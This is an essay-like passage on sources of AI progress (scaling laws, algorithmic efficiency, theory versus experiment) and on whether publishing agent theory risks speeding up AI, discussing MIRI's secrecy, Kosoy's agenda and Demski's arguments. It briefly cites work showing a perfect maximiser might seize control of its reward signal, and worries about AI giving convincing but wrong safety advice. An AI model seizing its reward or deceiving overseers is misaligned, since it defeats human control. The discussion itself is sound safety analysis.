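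Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla. According to *EfficientLLM* (2025), it had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same computation as Gopher. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.94, compared with 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher.

Researchers still disagree about why the 2020 rule was wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to extrapolation from the early stages of training. Other studies found that Kaplan's team had used small models, left some weights out of the count, and kept the warm-up at the start of training the same length for every model size. The newer rule, about 20 tokens per weight, minimises loss for a fixed training budget, but developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on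 much more text because it is cheaper to run.

Developers got little guidance from theory on any of this. Learning theorists had derived power laws for simpler problems, usually with exponents of 0.5 or 1. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 in real networks. Most attempts to explain the small exponents came after developers had started to rely on the measurements.

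### Measuring where progress comes from

Some researchers have tried to measure how much progress came from better algorithms and how much from faster hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 review of chess, Go and several other fields that found gains from algorithms 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. For image recognition, the 2020 paper found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

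Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected published results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which better algorithms make each weight and each token go further every year:

$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{at})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{bt})^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time in years, a and b are the yearly rates of improvement, and the other letters are constants that set how loss falls with model size and data. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, training would have become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023. The computation used in training grew about a million-fold over the same years. Ho and colleagues credited 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance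 to scale and the rest to algorithms.

These figures are rough. Ho and colleagues never observed a 22,000-fold gain directly, and their method cannot separate better algorithms from better training text. Newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of newness from the effect of size. Whitfill later argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimate about tenfold. Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's contribution at a factor of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 46.

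In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started with a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Together, the changes they tested, including the move from an LSTM to a Transformer, improved efficiency by 7.9 times at this scale, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably do worse than in the original Model T.

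They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in computation reduced the avoidable part of the loss by about 19% for Transformers and 14% for LSTMs, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. At the typical training budget for a notable model in 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for 88% of that gain.

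That total is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million weights. Judging by the reported sizes, the largest runs used less than a ten-thousandth of the 2023 budget. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% gives estimates from 485 to 35,860, or from 17 to 2,160,000 if the curves are not tied to the measured losses. The finding that a few changes matter much more at large scale seems more reliable than any of the totals.

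*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this finding but suggests another possible cause. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models. If their computing budgets had stayed flat, they might have put more effort into algorithms that help small models. If so, hardware influenced both which ideas researchers looked for and how well those ideas worked.

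The table lists the changes that Gundlach and colleagues considered, the estimated gain from each, and where each idea came from. The first two gains are for the 2023 budget. The next four come from tests on small models, and the last three come from other researchers' work.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | Research on machine translation |
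| Chinchilla's balance of size and data | 3.7 times | Curves fitted to over 400 training runs |
| Normalising before each layer instead of after | 1.87 times | Trial, with later analysis of why it helps |
| Adam instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 times | Optimisation research |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.44 times | A derivation from how relative position should affect attention |
| SwiGLU, a new rule for each unit's output | 1.17 times | Trial |
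| Networks that use only some of their weights for each token | Up to 2 times | Neural network research from 1991 |
| Better ways to divide text into tokens | 1.68 times | Data compression and translation research |
| Better training data | Up to 3 times | Filtering and comparing datasets |

None of these changes came from a theory of agency. Schmidhuber co-invented the LSTM, but he did so six years before proposing the Gödel machine, and the LSTM came from an analysis of why training signals fade over many steps. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to make tokens, adapts a 1994 compression method that replaces frequent pairs of symbols with a single new symbol and does not use Solomonoff's theory.

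Both studies cover only pretraining, the stage in which models learn to predict text. They leave out reinforcement learning, where the theory of Markov decision processes supplied part of the method. This is a large omission, given that Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation would have.

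### The "Bitter Lesson" and the alchemy debate

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson*, drawing on 70 years of AI research, that general methods which take advantage of computation eventually work best because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, researchers who build their own knowledge of a task into a program gain at first, but larger, simpler systems later overtake them. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and he named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

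This is an argument against building in human knowledge, not against mathematical theory in general. Sutton had spent much of his career on the theory of reinforcement learning. AIXI even fits his description, since it has no built-in knowledge of any task and consists entirely of learning and search. But a method also has to make good use of the computation available. AIXI does not, and neither did MC-AIXI on images.

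The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He objected that human ingenuity had gone into the successes as well, since people designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in an image. The AlexNet paper supports him, because it deliberately used a design with built-in knowledge of images. Sutton could answer that this design contains far less human knowledge than the hand-designed features it replaced.

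Ali Rahimi had started a sharper argument in December 2017, when he said in an award speech at NIPS, the leading machine learning conference, that machine learning "has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Alchemists had made useful discoveries too, but their theories were wrong. He and Benjamin Recht had won the award for an older paper on a mathematically well-understood method. According to a listener's notes in *NIPS 2017 videos (if anybody is interested)* (2017), Rahimi complained that researchers were applying fragile methods to problems they did not understand. He also said he missed the "rigor police" of earlier conferences.

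One of his examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors said in 2015 that it works by keeping each layer's inputs from shifting as the earlier layers change. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues deliberately added such shifts to a network with batch normalisation, and it still trained about as well, so the usual explanation was probably wrong. When Noam Shazeer introduced SwiGLU in 2020, he offered no explanation for its success and attributed it to "divine benevolence".

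LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is valuable, but argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), LeCun likened using only methods with a good theory to searching for lost keys where the light is best. In his view, this attitude had led researchers to neglect neural networks for over ten years.

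The record mostly supports LeCun on the order of events. AlexNet, the Transformer and the scaling laws all worked before anyone could explain them well, and DQN succeeded even though theory had given reasons to doubt that it would. But the scaling laws also show that a lack of theory can waste computation. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM trained on fewer than two tokens per weight, close to the 2020 rule, and Ho and colleagues estimate that the newer rule would have reached the same loss with a half to a quarter of the computation. A sound theory might have revealed the mistake before companies spent money on it. Both men were arguing about theories of how networks learn, not asking for a better theory of agents.

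### Advances that began with theory

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, are a strong example of theory coming first. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues borrowed an idea from statistical physics, which describes how a drop of ink spreads until the water is evenly coloured. They gradually added noise to images until nothing else was left, and trained a network to reverse the process in small steps. A trained network can then start from pure noise and produce a new image. At step t, the noisy image is

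$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

where x₀ is the original image, ε is random noise, and ᾱ is the fraction of the signal's variance that remains. If a pixel has a value of 0.8, ᾱ is 0.25 and the noise is 1, the noisy pixel is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.87 × 1, or about 1.27. A network that correctly predicts the noise can work backwards to 0.8. Real networks predict it imperfectly, so they remove a little at a time.

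In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel found by experiment that their diffusion model produced better images when they dropped the weights that the theory assigned to errors at different steps. The model's score on a standard measure of distance from real images fell from 13.5 to 3.2. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon had developed a closely related method in 2019, starting from a statistical technique for estimating probability distributions. Diffusion models would therefore probably have appeared without the physics, but both routes began with mathematics.

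Theory also helped developers choose settings for large networks. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights, and the best value for a small network is often wrong for a large one. Testing many values on a large network is expensive. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues solved much of this problem by analysing what happens as a network's layers become infinitely wide.

A unit in a layer of width n adds up n weighted inputs. With an optimiser such as Adam, each weight changes by roughly the learning rate, and many of these changes push the total in the same direction, so the total changes by about n times the learning rate. To keep that change the same size as the width grows, the learning rate for these weights has to shrink as 1/n. If 0.01 works best at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.01/16, or about 0.0006, at a width of 4,096. In 2022 Yang and colleagues tuned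 a model with 40 million weights and transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as training it.

Developers can get some of this benefit without the theory. Gundlach and colleagues found the best learning rate for several small models and fitted a curve to predict it for larger ones. The theory gave a reason to trust such extrapolation and showed which other settings had to change with size, so it probably made some expensive experiments unnecessary.

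The theory of diffusion describes how to recover data from noise, and Yang's describes how a network's internal signals change during training. Neither is a theory of agency, because neither includes actions, a goal or an environment that responds to what the system does. Engineers can use either one to build an agent, such as a robot controller that generates movements by diffusion, but they have to get the goal from somewhere else. Both theories also start from networks that people can already train, and engineers can use them to compute specific quantities, such as the noise to predict or the learning rate to set, whereas they can't compute anything directly from AIXI's formula.

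## The dispute over whether agent theory is risky to publish

Engineers have got little out of AIXI, and some researchers who study ideal agents for the sake of safety take this as a sign that they don't need to keep their work secret. Others have disagreed strongly enough to keep theirs secret. Critics of the field use the same history to argue that such research doesn't help with safety either.

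### MIRI's decision to keep its research private

People who urge caution argue that understanding how any agent can learn and plan with limited computing power helps safety researchers make a capable agent safe, but also brings them closer to building one. The theory may look harmless for years, because other people have to turn it into algorithms and wait for computers that can run them, and nobody can take the paper back once the effect is visible.

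Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, took this worry seriously. From 2014 it studied agents that are part of the world they reason about. Unlike AIXI, which is modeled as separate from its environment, a real machine is smaller than the world around it and may have to reason about itself.

MIRI's best-known result, logical induction (2016), is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. It works like a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The prices are the probabilities, and the algorithm sets them so that no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If fast programs can't find a pattern in the digits of pi, a share in "this distant digit is a 7" should end up trading at about 10 cents.

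In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes this as the policy for its research overall. In *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI's director, Nate Soares, used two comparisons to explain the risk of publishing.

The first was interval arithmetic, which calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. For the square root of a number between 2.0 and 2.1, it gives a range of 1.41 to 1.45. This protects the user from hidden rounding errors but does not make any calculation faster, so publishing it could not speed up AI. The second was probability theory, which was central to how people discovered machine learning. It can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, and a programmer can build a network that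 does so without thinking much about probability. Soares could not tell which of the two a successful theory of safe AI would resemble. He thought it very hard to predict what ideas an insight might lead to five or ten years later, so he favoured long delays before release.

Most of Soares's other reasons had little to do with danger. Writing papers took time away from research, and few outsiders wanted half-finished ideas. Researchers also said they thought more freely in closed meetings because they didn't have to check each idea for possible misuse before sharing it. Soares accepted that some of the fears might turn out to be "paranoid or silly", and that secrecy would make it harder to recruit, raise money and get criticism from other scientists. MIRI's policy was partly a bet that a small group would work faster in private, so it is weaker evidence of a known hazard than its reputation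 suggests.

The secret work was also closer to engineering than logical induction had been. MIRI was looking for new foundations for optimisation that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, but easier to understand and direct. Soares did not expect these methods to compete with existing machine learning any time soon.

At the end of 2020 MIRI announced that this programme had largely failed, and in 2024 it turned mainly to policy and public communication. It has published little of the secret research, so outsiders cannot judge whether releasing it would have helped anyone build more capable systems. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change, arguing that capabilities research has to slow down if safety research can't be sped up enough. The expectation that powerful AI will arrive soon also weakens one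 of the reasons for secrecy because, as Soares had pointed out, a new theory has little time to influence capabilities if deep learning is already close to general AI.

MIRI's caution about logical induction has probably been unnecessary so far. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that MIRI had tried "paranoidly" to make sure the result wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although it involved no practical engineering. Ten years later, no leading AI system is known to use logical induction.

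### Kosoy's learning theory programme

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose work MIRI has helped fund, starts from AIXI and tries to add what it lacks. She became interested in the subject after finding papers by Schmidhuber and Hutter. Thinking about their mathematics later convinced her that an AI could be far more capable than people and indifferent to them. AIXI therefore helped bring her into safety research, much as it did Leike.

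Kosoy wants a theory of agents that learn efficiently with limited computing power. She hopes to replace AIXI's mixture of all programs with a narrower set of hypotheses that still covers most of the real world but has enough structure for a fast algorithm to learn from. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she also outlines a design for an AI that would work out its user's values and act on them.

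Kosoy has been careful about what she says in public. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo suggested that reinforcement learning might make language models more powerful, and she declined to speculate about what was needed because "it's not good information to have out there". But she also told him that one way her theory might help is by leading to completely new kinds of AI algorithm. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for her research group, goes further. It says the theory may explain how algorithms can learn from exponentially less data and computation, and may lead to competitors to deep learning. Another part of the programme would formalise recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve. The proposal lists hiring the wrong person, hiring nobody and choosing an unproductive direction as likely ways to fail, but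 doesn't mention that the research might succeed and someone else might use it to build an unsafe system.

That omission may only reflect the question on the form. Kosoy also has a reason to want capable algorithms, since she thinks people will need powerful, safe AI systems to defend themselves against dangerous ones. But an algorithm that learns from exponentially less data would be useful to anyone building AI, and they could use it without adopting her safety design. Kosoy continues to publish, with papers in 2024 and 2025 and a series of video lectures, so she seems to consider the current results safe to share.

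### Whether a theory can help safety alone

Those who favour openness can point out that Hutter published AIXI in 2000 and that no leading AI system has come from it in 26 years. MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI, learned only small games. If companies with billions of dollars to spend have found little use for the theory, one more paper about ideal agents is unlikely to change much.

Sceptics of the whole approach agree that the theory is too remote from language models to improve them, but conclude that it may also be too remote to make them safe. They complain that researchers have failed to connect idealised agents with real systems, and ask for predictions testable on current models.

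Defenders have some evidence that the theory applies to real systems. Bloem's experiments, for instance, showed that artificial data inspired by Solomonoff's theory can prepare a network to predict real text. But this doesn't help the case that publishing is harmless, because predicting text better is a gain in capability. As researchers find more such evidence, the theory's past uselessness becomes a weaker reason to publish.

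The sceptics' argument is weaker against theories that identify dangers. A theory usually has to lead to a runnable algorithm to improve an AI system, but it can help with safety just by showing that a plan will fail. In 2011, for example, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau used ideal agents similar to AIXI to show why a perfect maximiser might seize control of its reward signal. Their work did not provide a better way to train a network. Proofs that some kinds of safety test cannot work would be similarly hard to misuse.

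Other questions in the field are harder to classify. *My research agenda in agent foundations* asks how to tell whether a machine learning system contains an agent, and whether a powerful optimiser can be confined to a limited domain. An answer to the confinement question would mostly help people who want to restrict their systems. A way to detect agents would help inspectors, but a developer could also use it during training to make a system more agent-like. In 2026 critics made a similar objection to research that looks for short explanations of how AI models perform difficult tasks, since a short explanation may reveal how to perform them with less computation.

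Research therefore seems able to help safety without helping capability, but mainly through limits, warnings and some kinds of monitoring. A method for building a safe and competitive agent will almost always improve capability too, since nobody would use it if it didn't work well.

### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Abram Demski, who had long worked on agent theory at MIRI, argued for more sharing in early 2025. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (Demski, 2025), he worried that companies would ask AI systems how to make much more powerful AI safe, receive convincing but wrong answers, and act on them. He thought ideas from logical induction might reduce this danger by making AI reasoning more coherent. He acknowledged that people he knew had long feared mainstream developers would use logical induction to improve capabilities. His proposal accepts some of that risk in exchange for AI systems that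 are better at safety research.

One commenter replied that this gains nothing if the improvement also brings dangerous abilities closer by the same amount. Safety researchers who only wanted more helpful AI could wait six months for it, the commenter argued, but they would be no better prepared. Demski answered that it matters whether an AI admits ignorance or invents a plausible solution. He agreed that sharing almost any insight relevant to capabilities would be a mistake if the leading companies would press ahead even when their own AI doubted that it was safe.

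*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* makes a related objection, that the same weaknesses, such as poor judgement on messy questions, may hold back both safety research and general AI research. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo raises a similar concern about Resolution, an organisation that plans to automate safety research. He worries that it will end up speeding up capabilities, because an automated safety researcher and an automated capabilities researcher are such similar goals. Ngo is not a neutral observer, as Resolution had withdrawn a job offer to him, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

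Public funders seem less worried about theory. The Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), openly invites research in learning theory, including impossibility results and new algorithmic designs. These are individual statements, so they cannot show which view is more common. Still, much of the concern seems to have moved from theories of agency to AI systems that do research.

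Self-interest can bias people on every side of the dispute. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* warned that the benefits of such work lie so far in the future that researchers can justify almost any conclusion and will tend to decide that their own work does more good than harm. Secrecy can also flatter researchers, because treating an idea as too dangerous to publish implies that it is important.

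### Turing and the first computers

Alan Turing's work is a popular example of theory coming before practice. In 1936, while working on a problem in logic, he described a universal machine that could imitate any other computing machine by reading a description of it from a tape. Nobody had yet built a general-purpose computer. If his theory made computers possible, then an abstract paper can change the world within a few years. That would support both the value of theory and the fear of publishing it.

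Some early work on programmable computers did not draw on Turing's theory. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer in the 1830s, a century before Turing's paper, though he never finished building it. Konrad Zuse, an engineer who wanted to avoid long calculations by hand, completed a working programmable computer in Berlin in 1941, apparently without knowing about Turing.

Turing has a better claim to the stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. John von Neumann, whose 1945 design for one was influential, had known Turing at Princeton. A colleague, Stanley Frankel, recalled decades later that von Neumann had urged him to read the 1936 paper during the war. But the 1945 design does not cite it, and the engineers J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly were already working on stored programs when von Neumann joined them. The link is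 clearer in Britain. Turing designed a computer there in 1945, and his former teacher Max Newman founded the Manchester laboratory where the first stored program ran in 1948.

Turing's theory influenced several of the people who built early computers, and probably gave them a clearer idea of how general such machines could be. But practical computers would very probably have arrived at about the same time without it, because wartime demand for calculation and advances in electronics were pushing engineers in the same direction, so the example is weak evidence for either side.

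### How far past cases can bound the risk

Even a long list of harmless theories would leave a good deal of uncertainty. If each theory independently has a probability p of greatly speeding up AI, the probability that n of them in a row fail to do so is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each theory had a 26% chance of causing harm, the chance that all ten would be harmless is about 5%, so ten harmless cases are barely compatible with a one-in-four risk from the next theory. With only three harmless cases, the risk could be as high as 63% by the same standard. The cases around AIXI are far from independent, since Hutter, Legg and Veness appear in most of them, so the effective number of cases is closer to three than the raw count suggests.

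These are upper limits, and the real risk may be much lower. Good reasons to think so include the impossible amount of computation AIXI needs and the number of discoveries that came from experiments. But those reasons come from understanding the cases, not from counting them.

The choice of cases could bias the result in either direction. Well-known theories are more likely than obscure ones to have influenced anything, so focusing on them would make theory look more powerful than it usually is. But people tend to stop thinking of a theory as a theory of agency once it becomes ordinary engineering, as has happened with Markov decision processes, dynamic programming and planning by search. Leaving these out excludes the successes. Theories that were kept secret are also missing.

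Some of the ideas that have failed so far may also find a use later. The table shows how long it took for several ideas to be used prominently. The dates are a matter of judgement, because most of these ideas had smaller uses earlier.

| Idea | Published | Prominent use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal machine | 1936 | Manchester computer, 1948 | 12 years |
| Q-learning | 1989 | DQN, 2013 | 24 years |
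| Policy gradients | 1992 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 30 years |
| AIXI | 2000 | None by 2026 | At least 26 years |

In 2010, Q-learning was 21 years old and had produced nothing like a general game player. The comparison is generous to AIXI, since Q-learning was by then a standard method that anyone could run on small problems. But it does show that 26 years is too short to rule out a later effect from AIXI, let alone from logical induction, which is only ten years old.

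The relevance of the historical record also depends on whether future theories resemble past ones. AIXI was harmless largely because nobody could compute it, and Kosoy aims to remove that obstacle. AIXI's record is a reason to doubt that she will succeed soon, but it provides little information about what would happen if she did, and most of the danger lies in that case.

The delay between a theory's publication and its use may shrink. Every theory in the table went unused until people read it, saw a use for it and wrote the code. In 2025 one of Demski's colleagues worried that future AI systems will read everything that safety researchers publish now. If those systems can also turn mathematics into working programs, they might quickly find a use for a paper that human engineers would have ignored for 20 years.
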